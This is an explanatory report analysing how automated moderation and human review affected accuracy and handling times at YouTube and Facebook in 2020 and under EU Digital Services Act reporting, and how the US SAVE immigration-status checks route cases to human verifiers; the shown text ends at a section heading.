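Which result is better depends on the harm that each mistake does. Let p be the probability that an unreviewed video breaks the rules, H the harm from leaving a violating video up, and W the harm from removing an acceptable one. Removal without review does less harm on average when

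p > W / (W + H)

If wrongly removing a video is as harmful as leaving a violating one up, software should remove a video only when it is more likely than not to be a violation. If leaving a violating video up is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%. Withholding strikes and offering a quick appeal both reduce the harm of a wrongful removal, which makes a lower threshold easier to defend.

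YouTube's policy roughly followed this logic. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Violent extremism removals rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter to 921,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube acknowledged that it had removed more acceptable videos in these areas as a result. Its child-safety removals included videos of dares and challenges posted innocently.

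### Errors and appeals at YouTube

The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under the new arrangement. The table compares it with the previous quarter, using removal figures from Tubefilter, appeal counts from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020) and approximate reinstatement figures from The Independent.

| YouTube videos | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
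|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstated share of appeals | 25% | about 50% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 6.7 | 14.1 |

TheWrap gives a lower figure for first-quarter removals, 5.6 million, which would fit YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. With either figure, appeals grew roughly in step with removals, so the doubling of appeals is weak evidence that accuracy had fallen. YouTube would have received many more appeals even if it had made mistakes at the same rate as before.

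The share of appeals that led to reinstatement is better evidence. Assuming the second quarter had the same baseline of appeals and reinstatements as the first, the additional 159,000 appeals led to about 120,000 reinstatements, a success rate of 75%. Many of the extra removals that owners contested were evidently mistakes.

It is much harder to tell how many of the uncontested removals were mistakes. The 161,000 reinstatements are 1.4% of removals, but the true share of mistakes is probably higher. Three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to the BBC, and most owners of such videos may not have bothered to appeal, especially if they had received no strike. If the videos that nobody appealed were acceptable as often as the appealed ones, about 5.6 million removals would have been wrong. That figure is almost certainly too high, since people who know they broke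 a rule have little reason to appeal.

YouTube had expected more appeals and assigned extra resources to them. For many videos, human review now took place after removal and only if the owner appealed, rather than before removal when software flagged the video. This required far less labour, since software was the first to detect 10.8 million of the videos that YouTube removed in the second quarter, or about 119,000 a day, while owners filed about 3,600 appeals a day. The actual reduction in work was smaller because people still reviewed some videos before removal, but the difference explains how a depleted workforce could handle a record number of removals.

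Much of the burden fell on owners whose acceptable videos were removed. Normally, a reviewer might have cleared such a video without its owner learning of the flag. Now the owner had to notice the removal, appeal and wait while the video was offline. YouTube gives creators 30 days to appeal, according to its *Transparency Report*, so the final decision can come more than a month after the removal. It can also fall in a later quarter, so second-quarter reinstatements are not an exact measure of second-quarter mistakes.

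### The work Facebook could not send home

Facebook's results varied much more by category. The table shows how many pieces of content it acted on, for example by removing them or covering them with a warning. The figures for the first two quarters come mainly from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Most of those for the third come from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* by Guy Rosen, who was Facebook's vice president of integrity.

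| Content acted on, in millions | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 | 0.911 | 1.3 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.275 | 1.3 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.479 | 1.0 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
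| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

In the second quarter, actions on suicide and self-injury content fell by 46% on Facebook and 79% on Instagram, and actions on child exploitation content on Instagram fell by about half. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed these declines to the shortage of reviewers. He wrote that the company relied heavily on people to judge this material and to improve the software that finds copies of it.

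Much of this work was unsuitable for reviewers' homes. Facebook had said in March that some of it could not be done remotely for safety, privacy and legal reasons. On a press call in August, Rosen said that graphic material was very hard to review with other people around (Facebook, 2020). The company wanted reviewers to see it in a more controlled environment and was bringing a small number of them back to offices. It had announced in April that returning would be voluntary.

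By the time of that call, most reviewers were working again, from home. Rosen had no exact figure for the loss of capacity, and said it also depended on what people could review where they were. Thousands of reviewers at home could shorten the queues for milder content but not the queue for graphic material. Each kind of content in effect had its own capacity and utilisation, so the shortage of reviewers for graphic material would not have been visible in a total headcount.

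By contrast, Facebook's actions on hate speech more than doubled, and the share that the company detected before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95%. Actions on terrorism content rose from 6.3 million to 8.7 million. Automation apparently made up for the missing reviewers here, but some of the increase had other causes. Facebook had already expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian in the first quarter and improved its detection of English hate speech. It had also brought forward a planned reorganisation in which software prioritised the most critical content for reviewers, whether users or software had found it.

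More removals do not necessarily mean better decisions, and Facebook had lost one of the main ways to check whether its removals were correct. It could not always offer appeals, so the number of appeals fell to almost zero. Staff instead looked for patterns in users' disagreements and restored posts in bulk. Gizmodo counted 533,000 posts that Facebook removed under its terrorism rules and then restored without an appeal, equal to about 6% of the terrorism content it acted on that quarter. Bulk restoration can correct a software fault that affects many posts, but it can easily miss an isolated mistake.

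### How much the outage explains

Rosen's explanation for the fall in suicide and self-injury content is plausible, but the decline began too early for the outage to explain all of it. According to Gizmodo, Facebook acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019 and 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. Reviewers began to go home on 16 March, so the outage covered at most 16 of that quarter's 91 days. Even if Facebook had acted on nothing in those 16 days, that would explain only about 0.9 million of the 3.3 million drop.

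The amount and kind of content also changed. YouTube's watch time rose by 25% worldwide in the first quarter of 2020, according to YouTube (2021). Facebook also reported a surge in app use, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* (2020). Both companies had to enforce rules on false claims about the virus, and Facebook removed more than 7 million pieces of harmful Covid-19 misinformation from April to June. Some of the extra work would have arisen even if no reviewers had been sent home.

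Ordinary software faults can look like the effects of missing reviewers. In March, Facebook wrongly marked links to The Atlantic and BuzzFeed as spam, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, blamed an error in a separate system. Later in the year, Facebook took fewer actions on child exploitation content, partly because of a fault in the software that matches known images and videos. Rosen said the other reason was the end of a spike in viral content, according to Facebook's press-call transcript, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), which covers the last quarter of 2020.

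Prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content, is a better measure of harm because it includes content the company missed. Facebook could not calculate prevalence for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity in the second quarter of 2020 because it had prioritized removing harmful content over measurement. Sending reviewers home therefore interrupted some of the measurements that would have shown the effects of their absence.

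Neither company published completion times for the period, although EU law now requires large platforms to report median times for complaints. The closest substitute at YouTube is the share of removed videos that nobody had watched. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* put it at 42% for the second quarter of 2020. According to YouTube's record of changes to its data, the share was 64.7% in the last quarter of 2019, counting only removed videos that software had flagged first. The comparable share for the second quarter would be at most 44%, even if software had flagged every unwatched video.

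If removal without review had made YouTube faster overall, this share would more likely have risen than fallen. But the mix of removed videos had also changed, with child safety overtaking spam as the most common reason for removal, and broader removal criteria may have caught videos that had been online for some time. The figures therefore don't suggest that removals became faster, but they are too indirect to prove that removals became slower.

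In an outside study, *Covid-related misinformation on YouTube*, Knuutila, Herasimenka and colleagues (2020) identified 8,105 videos that had circulated on social media and that YouTube removed for false claims about Covid-19 between October 2019 and June 2020. YouTube took an average of 41 days to remove the videos for which they had data. This average combines videos from before and after the office closures, so it cannot isolate the effect of losing reviewers. Some of the delay may also have come from settling the policy rather than waiting for review, since YouTube did not add a page on Covid-19 misinformation to its rules until May 2020.

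### Recovery

The strongest evidence for Rosen's explanation is that enforcement actions recovered when reviewers returned. In the third quarter, Instagram's actions on suicide and child exploitation content were back at their first-quarter levels. In the fourth, actions on suicide and self-injury content rose to 2.5 million on Facebook and 3.4 million on Instagram. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, attributed the rise to increased reviewer capacity. A fall followed by a recovery is harder to explain by chance than a fall alone. But Instagram's total was by then more than twice its level before the outage, so capacity may not have been the only influence.

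Facebook never reviewed some reports, so it avoided part of the long recovery that usually follows an outage. Returning staff could spend more of their time on new content, but the people who had made those reports never got a decision.

Some effects may have lasted longer than the staff shortage. In February 2021, Facebook policy manager Varun Reddy told a briefing that the fall in human decisions had affected how well the company's AI worked over time, because it learns from moderators. Quartz, which reported his remarks, gave no measure of the effect. Facebook's rising detection rates are compatible with his claim because they leave out hate speech that neither software nor users found. Of the hate speech that Facebook removed in the last quarter of 2020, software found 97% before users reported it.

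In November 2020, more than 200 Facebook workers said in an open letter that the company was calling moderators back to offices because its attempt to rely more on automation had "failed" (Michigan Public, 2020). The signatories were arguing over their own safety and the value of their work, but their claim that software could not respond quickly enough to self-harm or child abuse fits the second-quarter figures.

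YouTube had begun to bring more reviewers back by September 2020, but in April 2021 it was still relying more on software because infections were rising in parts of the world. In the third quarter of 2022, it removed 5.6 million videos (Google, 2022). Owners appealed roughly 271,000 of those removals, and YouTube reinstated about 29,000 videos, or 11% of those appealed. That is about 5 reinstatements per 1,000 removals, compared with 14 during the outage. A later edition of the Transparency Report lists 9.1 million removals and 46,372 reinstatements, which is almost the same rate.

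These rates suggest that the rise in contested mistakes was temporary, but small differences between quarters mean little. YouTube changed how it counted appeals in June 2020 and later cut its reinstatement total for the third quarter of 2023 by 15% because of reporting bugs.

The 2020 reviewer shortage only partly shows what happens when a platform cuts its reviewers on purpose. A company that plans a cut can test its software first and keep office staff for graphic material, whereas in 2020 the shortage was worst in the categories that depended most on people. However, a permanent cut would leave the software with fewer human decisions to learn from.

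Since 10 March 2025, YouTube may give videos an additional review, possibly by a person, when checking whether they are suitable for advertising. YouTube says this should make monetization decisions more accurate, but some may take up to 24 hours.

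## Reported handling times under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to publish how long they take to handle reports of illegal content and complaints about their own decisions. Neither YouTube nor Facebook published such times for 2020, and Meta would not promise median times for cross-check. The DSA figures cover many services and appear regularly, so they are the best public source on completion times in content moderation. But each company calculates its own medians, and they differ in what they count and when they start measuring.

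### What platforms have to report

A notice is a report that a particular post, video or account is illegal, and anyone can send one. A complaint contests a decision the platform has made. It may come from a user whose post the platform removed or from someone whose notice it rejected. Software often makes the original decision. In the first half of 2025, it carried out 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

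A platform must report how many notices it received, how many it handled by automated means alone, what it did about them and the median time it took to act. It gives separate figures for notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in illegal content and whose notices get priority. It must also report how many complaints it received, the median time it took to decide them, how many decisions it reversed and the error rates of its automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months instead of every year, and add details of their moderators and the languages they speak, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

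Article 20(6), the act's main rule on human review, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Software alone can decide a notice if the platform discloses this. The rule on complaints is looser than Colorado's, under which the reviewer should consider the primary evidence. Supervision could mean that a person studies every complaint or approves what the software proposes, and the second would be much faster.

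Platforms at first chose their own formats and categories, which made their reports hard to compare. A common template has applied to data from 1 July 2025 onwards, and the first reports to use it came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). A second round followed in August 2026.

### Times from July to December 2025

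The table covers the first half-year under the template. Its figures come from Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the reports from eight social media services. The reversal rate is the share of complaints that led the platform to change its decision fully or partly.

| Service | Notices per month | Handled by software | Median time for notices | Complaints per month | Median time for complaints | Reversal rate |
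|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 56,000 | 57% | 0 hours | 67,000 | 4 hours | 27% |
| X | 66,000 | 1% | 3 hours | 105,000 | 104 hours | 6% |
| TikTok | 116,000 | not reported | 6 hours | 2,513,000 | 1.9 hours | 46% |
| Facebook | 129,000 | 0% | 15 hours | 1,082,000 | 1.1 hours | 30% |
| Instagram | 58,000 | 0% | 48 hours | 1,413,000 | 0.2 hours | 40% |
| Snapchat | 1,070 | 0% | 63 hours | 21,000 | 11 hours | 12% |

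Tumblr, a blogging platform too small for the six-monthly duty, uses software to detect prohibited posts, but a person reviews every notice and every appeal. Tumblr's *Government Information Requests*, a set of transparency pages, lists 120 notices of illegal content for the half-year, or 20 a month, and about 1,400 user appeals a month. Tumblr reversed its decision in 42% of those appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates. Reviewing every notice takes few staff when there are only 20 a month. Facebook also has people review its notices, but it receives more than 6,000 times as many.

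### Automation and the time to act on notices

YouTube has the most automation and the shortest median handling time, but its median is a poor measure of how fast its reviewers work. Software handles more than half of its notices, so the median would still be zero if the other 43% took a month.

The automated notices are probably the easier ones. About 61% of YouTube's notices concern copyright, and the Danish centre points out that software can presumably settle many of these by scanning the video. A claim of defamation or hate speech requires more judgement. The gap between YouTube's zero hours and Facebook's 15 therefore probably reflects both automation and a difference in the cases.

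Among the services that report no automation, the medians range from 10 hours at Pinterest to 416 hours (more than 17 days) at LinkedIn. X has almost no automation and a median of 3 hours. Manual review can therefore be fast or very slow. Only one service is heavily automated, so we cannot conclude from these figures that automation shortens the median.

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, are the most useful pair to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) notes that they share guidelines, procedures and moderators. Neither platform uses software to decide notices, but Instagram's median handling time is more than three times Facebook's. The level of automation therefore does not explain the difference, which may come from the mix of notices or the order in which they are handled.

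Facebook's median handling time also rose, from 9.2 hours in the first half of 2025 to 15 hours in the second, without any change in automation. Staff reviewed all notices by hand, except duplicates, to which Meta applied the earlier manual decision. The number of notices rose by 18% and the median by 63%. A team working close to capacity would show this pattern. However, the common template took effect between the two periods, so a change in counting could account for part of the rise.

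### Complaints and the human-review rule

Six of the eight services handle complaints faster than notices, often much faster, although complaints should take longer if the need for a person were the main cause of delay. Instagram's median is 12 minutes for a complaint and two days for a notice. LinkedIn takes 7 hours for a complaint and 416 hours for a notice. YouTube and X are slower with complaints, at YouTube mainly because software handles most of the notices.

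One reason is that the two queues contain different work. A reviewer who receives a notice may have to apply national law. Meta, for example, first checks the post against its own rules and considers its legality only if the post passes. A complaint usually concerns the platform's own rules, which its moderators apply every day. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

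Reviewers may also have little to read. The Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's complaint systems do not let users add explanations or evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A reviewer who sees only the post can decide quickly, but without context from the user that might change the result. If Meta had to accept such evidence, its complaint times would probably rise.

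The Danish centre also could not tell from the reports whether algorithms or people examined the complaints. TikTok reports having 3,674 moderators and receives about 2.5 million complaints a month, or 684 per moderator. These would take each moderator 11 hours a month at one minute per complaint, and a full 160-hour month at 14 minutes. By this rough estimate, moderators could look briefly at every complaint but could not review each one thoroughly.

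Median handling times do not follow the number of complaints per moderator. Snapchat receives about 15 complaints a month per moderator, yet its median is almost six times TikTok's. X receives about 99 and has a median of 104 hours. The comparison is crude because moderators have other duties, and platforms can count someone who works only a few hours a month as a moderator. But a shortage of moderators alone would not produce this order. How much of the decision software prepares, or what priority moderators give to complaints, may matter more.

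X's figures also need correcting for the roughly 71% of complaints that never got a decision. X reversed about 6% of all complaints, but about 21% of those it decided. Trujillo and colleagues explain that the undecided category can include withdrawn complaints. If users withdrew all of them, X had no extra backlog. If all of them were still waiting, the backlog grew by about 446,000 in six months, and the median handling time for decided complaints would leave out most of the delay.

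Reversal rates vary widely depending on the rule a platform applied. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored posts equal to 94% of the complaints about removals under its cybersecurity rules, but 12% under its rules on hateful conduct. A platform's overall rate can therefore change when the mix of posts it removes changes, even if its accuracy in each category stays the same. Across all platforms, users contested 165 million decisions in the act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission.

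### Priority for trusted flaggers

Trusted flaggers usually get a much faster response than ordinary users. At Snapchat, their median is 5 hours instead of 63, and at Instagram it is 10.7 hours instead of 48. X and TikTok each take one hour. Giving trusted flaggers priority delays other users very little, because the eight services together receive about 540 ordinary notices for every one from a trusted flagger. Meta's listed accounts, by contrast, created enough review work to crowd out other posts. Some of the difference in times may also arise because trusted flaggers are expert organisations that know what information a platform needs in a notice.

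The Digital Services Act sets no limit in hours. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, promises trusted flaggers a response within 48 hours. According to a discussion record from Better Internet for Kids (2026), the 48-hour limit is for complex cases in which Snap asks for more information, and the median response time is much lower.

YouTube is the exception, with a median of 21 hours for notices from trusted flaggers, the longest of the eight. It received only about 13 such notices a month, and few concerned copyright, so they may better show how long its human review takes. If YouTube's reviewers were as slow with ordinary notices, more than a fifth of those would take over 21 hours, although the published median is zero.

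Save the Children Denmark (Red Barnet), a trusted flagger, waited an average of 10 days for Instagram to respond, and 74 days in one case, according to figures that the Danish centre cites. Instagram's median of 10.7 hours could still be correct, because a median can be low even if a large minority of notices take weeks. The organisation sent Instagram only 28 cases in 2025, so its cases may have been unusual. It may also disagree with Instagram about when a notice has received a proper answer.

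### Slow subjects and small language teams

Notices in some categories take far longer to handle than the overall median. Snapchat's median is 10 hours for cyberbullying, 91 hours for deepfakes made without consent and 470 hours (about 20 days) for animal cruelty. LinkedIn's median is 96 hours for phishing, 315 hours for cyberstalking and 2,249 hours (about 94 days) for trademark infringement.

LinkedIn receives 285 notices a month, or about nine a day, and has 1,460 moderators. A general staff shortage is therefore an unlikely cause, although a small legal team could still have a queue. Trademark notices may also wait for documents. Tumblr, for example, asks for proof of a live registration before examining how the user uses the name. A median measured from notice to action would include the time the sender takes to find that proof.

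Review work is also divided by language. Meta reports 2,961 moderators who speak Spanish, but only three who speak Estonian, two who speak Latvian and one who speaks Maltese. If the Maltese speaker works a normal week, no moderator who reads the language is available about three-quarters of the time, and review of Maltese posts stops during that person's holidays unless Meta uses translation. Platforms report handling times for the whole EU, so a month-long wait for Maltese posts would barely change the published median.

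Error rates vary by language in the report for the first half of 2025. Meta measures error as the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Small numbers of reviewers do not explain the pattern, since Estonian had a rate of only 6.4% and Italian, with 433 reviewers, had 23.1%. All the language rates are higher than the overall rate, probably because the latter also covers accounts, which Facebook's software closes in very large numbers. The rates exclude mistakes that nobody contested or noticed.

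Under the new template, platforms also report recall, the share of violations that their software catches. YouTube reports an accuracy of 98.9% for its moderation of user content but a recall of only 0.15%. Both figures could be true if about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the software missed nearly all of them, because leaving the other items alone counts as correct. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that few violations are left for people to find and report.

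### What counts as a notice

Snapchat's median of 63 hours is not comparable with most of the others because the company changed what it counts. Before the template, it reported about 760,000 notices a month. It now reports about 1,000 because it counts only those submitted through a special form for illegal content, not reports that users make in the app. Pinterest counts the same way. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the company's first version on 1 April, so the February figures in the table may have changed.

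Platforms also differ in when they stop counting. Meta stops at the first action that follows a notice. If a notice lists two posts and Meta acts on one within 24 hours and on the other after seven days, it records 24 hours. Tumblr counts the time until it responds or acts. These rules can give different results for the same work, especially when a platform rejects most notices. Facebook took only nine actions for every 100 items that users reported, so a median based on action alone would cover a small minority of reported items.

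Handling times measured from a notice also leave out the time before anyone complained. Snap measures its global figures from when it detects a violation or receives a report. Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, measured from upload instead and found that posts stayed online for an average of 12 days on TikTok, 16.5 on Facebook and 18 on Snapchat before the platform acted. In the official records for Pinterest, the median time from a post's creation to the decision was 372 days. Most of those decisions did not follow a notice, and some probably concerned old posts that Pinterest had only just examined. The time since upload matters more for the harm a post does, but the time since the notice is a better measure of the review queue.

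### Comparison with the decision database

Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision, and the Commission publishes these records in a database. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of them with the eight services' reports for the second half of 2025. The number of actions that followed ordinary notices often differed between the database and the reports, although it should have been the same.

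| Service | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X | none | 388,095 |

Instagram's figures in the database and in its report differ by less than a tenth, while Snapchat recorded almost 600 times as many actions in the database as in its report. The narrow definition of a notice in Snapchat's report probably explains the gap, since in-app reports could easily have led to 1.8 million actions. If so, Snapchat's median covers only a tiny part of the work that users' reports create.

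The two sources also disagree about automation. Meta reports extensive automated moderation but labelled none of its decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions there as manual and dated them to the day the post appeared, which the study calls implausible. Some companies may classify a decision as automated if software proposed it, and others only if no person was involved. The shares in the handling-times table are therefore weaker evidence than their precision suggests.

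A mismatch between a company's report and the database does not show which is wrong. Trujillo and colleagues found the reports generally more complete than the database. They scored X's report 4.67 out of 5 for quality but gave its database records a 1, the lowest possible score. YouTube's report scored 3.5, the lowest of the eight. These scores cover format, consistency and completeness, not the accuracy of the median times. Outsiders cannot recalculate the medians from the database because it does not record when a notice arrived. The medians can be used to track one company over time if its definitions stay the same, but a ranking of companies by speed would be unreliable.

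### Outside dispute bodies

A user who disagrees with a platform's decision can also take it to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the act, which adds another human review queue. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a highly complex dispute, and its decision does not bind the platform. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

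Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision, and individual disputes took between two weeks and three months. The platforms' median times for handling complaints themselves are mostly a few hours, but these medians are not directly comparable with the centre's average.

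The centre spends much of this time waiting for platforms. After checking that a dispute is eligible, it asks the platform for the disputed post or other material. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions (72%) this way. If each of these used the full 30 days, waiting for platforms accounts for at least 22 of the 65 days on average, and adding reviewers at the centre would not shorten that part.

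Default decisions also distort the overturn rate. Where the centre saw the material, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. Including default decisions would raise the rate to 88%, but nobody had reviewed the merits of those cases. Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta does not have to restore the account, so a user can wait two months, win by default and remain suspended.

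Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Its 65-day average covers only finished disputes, so it may understate the wait for people who joined the queue during this growth. Subtracting decisions from eligible disputes gives an estimated 2,100 open disputes at the end of March, which would take two and a half months to decide at the year's average rate. The centre says it has taken steps to decide faster. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are also discussing common standards, which could reduce the wait for material.

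## Immigration-status checks for US benefits

Many US benefits and licences are open only to citizens and to immigrants with certain kinds of legal status. An agency handling an application for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, often cannot tell from the applicant's papers whether that status is current. It can check through Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), an online service that the federal government set up in 1987. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs SAVE. The US Solicitor General, Sauer (2026), told the Supreme Court in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that about 1,350 federal, state, local and tribal agencies use it.

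SAVE matches database records and does not use machine learning. It is a clear example of exception review, because software answers most requests and USCIS staff research the rest. The agency that took the application usually decides whether to send a case to those staff. A social media platform controls both its software and its reviewers, but an agency using SAVE can receive an inconclusive answer from the software and never ask for human review.

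### The steps of a check

The agency enters the applicant's name, date of birth and an identifying number, such as the one on a green card, into SAVE. SAVE searches several government databases and usually returns a result in 3 to 5 seconds, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements Program Issues* (2012). It returns either the person's status or a prompt to request "additional verification". The agency, not SAVE, then decides whether the person qualifies for the benefit.

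If the agency requests additional verification, a USCIS employee called a status verifier searches further databases and, where necessary, paper files. USCIS's *SAVE Verification Process* gives the standard time for this manual step as 3 to 5 federal working days. If the verifier still cannot establish a status, the agency sends copies of the applicant's documents for a third step.

Published times for that last step vary. The USCIS page lists another 3 to 5 working days, but GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, lists 10 to 20. The Social Security Administration's staff manual, *Requesting Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)*, lists 10 working days or less for most responses and up to 40 for a few. The slow cases often require a manual search through older records, and extra verifiers would do little to speed up that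 search.

The deferral rule covers more than failed record matches. GAO reports that USCIS programmed SAVE to send about 9% of the relevant immigration categories to a verifier every time. Some of these categories involve confidential information, and others depend on records that exist only on paper or that the software cannot readily reach. A prompt for additional verification is therefore not evidence that an applicant lacks legal status.

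### How many cases need a person

In fiscal 2010, more than 94% of the cases that returned a status did so without the manual step, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. Because so few cases went to review, the median completion time was a matter of seconds, however long the reviews took. If the other 6% took four working days each, the mean would be about a quarter of a working day, or two hours. If they took 15 working days each, the mean would be 0.9 of a working day.

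The 94% figure understates the need for human review because it excludes every case that never returned a status. GAO counted all the checks from fiscal 2012 to fiscal 2016 and found that 16% of them prompted the agency to request the manual step. Agencies did not request it in about 60% of those cases. The last column of the table shows the prompts minus those that agencies skipped.

| Fiscal year | Checks, millions | Prompts for the manual step, millions | Share of prompts skipped | Cases sent to a verifier, millions |
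|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.0 | 1.71 | 56% | 0.75 |
| 2013 | 13.2 | 2.02 | 53% | 0.95 |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 3.05 | 58% | 1.27 |
| 2015 | 21.2 | 3.53 | 62% | 1.34 |
| 2016 | 20.3 | 3.80 | 64% | 1.35 |

Of every 100 checks, about 84 received an automated answer, 6 or 7 went to a verifier and 10 stopped at the prompt. Without those 10, the automated share would be 93%, close to the figure for 2010. The two sets of numbers are therefore compatible, but the software could not answer about 16% of checks, more than twice the 6% implied by the 94% figure.

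### Agencies that skip the manual step

From fiscal 2012 to 2015, verifiers answered between 98.9% and 99.8% of requests within three working days. USCIS tested their accuracy by repeating a random sample of about 385 cases a month, and in 2015 it found 99% of the answers correct. In 30 of the 38 errors, the verifier failed to report a status that the person had. The test compared answers with the government's records, so an answer that matched an outdated record counted as correct.

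USCIS responded on time partly because agencies often did not request the manual step when the software prompted them to. If they had always done so, verifiers would have received about 2.5 times as many cases. Between 2014 and 2016, the annual number of prompts grew by about 750,000, but nearly nine-tenths of the increase never reached a verifier. USCIS might have hired more staff if it had received these cases, and some of them did not need research. But its response times are weak evidence of how it would have handled the full workload.

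Agencies sometimes had legitimate reasons to skip the manual step. Some applicants withdrew, or brought a different document that let the agency run a new automated check. In one state, people did not need legal status to get a driver's licence. USCIS did not record why agencies closed cases, so GAO could not separate these cases from improper omissions. However, 55 of the 494 agencies that received a prompt in fiscal 2016 never requested the manual step, which is hard to explain by withdrawals alone. Agencies that skipped it at least 98% of the time included a state children's health programme, a state unemployment insurance department and two county election offices.

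Confusion was one reason agencies skipped additional verification. USCIS told them in one part of its guidance that they "must" request it and in another that it "may" be necessary. Of the 12 agencies that discussed the requirement with GAO, nine said they fully understood it, but only three of those completed the step more than half the time. USCIS did not track whether users had taken the required training. It monitored 40 agencies that skipped the step from 2013 to 2015, but only four improved. The fee was 50 cents, so the delay and extra work for staff were probably bigger deterrents than the price.

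One state's motor vehicle department skipped the manual step in about 77% of the cases where the software prompted for it. A senior official there believed that an unverified result meant the applicant's documents were counterfeit. Staff usually asked the applicant to come back with different papers, and about half never returned. If the same share of everyone whose check the department skipped never returned, about 38 of every 100 applicants with a prompt left without a licence or a completed check. Some may not have been eligible, but others may have belonged to categories that the software always refers to a verifier. By contrast, the Illinois Department of Human Services' *Additional Verification*, a manual for benefit caseworkers, gives an apparently counterfeit document as a reason to request the manual step.

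Skipping a review can make an agency's completion times look better, because turning someone away at the counter closes the case in minutes, while following the procedure keeps it open for days. The 99% accuracy rate does not include the resulting mistakes, because no verifier saw those cases.

Even when agencies requested the step, they did not always know when the answer had arrived, because SAVE sent no alert and staff had to log in to check. At one motor vehicle department with about 29,000 prompts a year, staff might have to click through ten pages of cases. USCIS had created a website where applicants could check progress, but none of the four agencies that discussed it with GAO told applicants about it. The time until an agency acted on an answer could therefore be well over the three days in USCIS's statistics.

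### What agencies owe an applicant during a check

Agencies must complete every step SAVE requires before they deny a benefit or licence based on its response. USCIS's *Optimizing SAVE* (2025) repeats this rule, which includes submitting the applicant's documents when a verifier needs them. The rule does not require agencies to provide the benefit during the wait.

Section 1137 of the Social Security Act protects applicants for Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment compensation while the federal immigration check is pending. Once an applicant has supplied reasonable evidence of a qualifying status, the state may not delay, deny, reduce or end benefits on immigration grounds during that time. The applicant must still meet the other conditions, such as income limits. Because the default is to let the case through, a slow queue mainly creates a financial risk for the programme, which may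 pay someone who turns out to be ineligible.

Section 1137 does not cover driver's licences, so an applicant for one may have to wait for the result. A delay of several weeks can cause hardship for somebody who drives to work. Applicants for both benefits and licences depend on the agency to request the manual step.

### Delays and duplicate requests in 2022 and 2023

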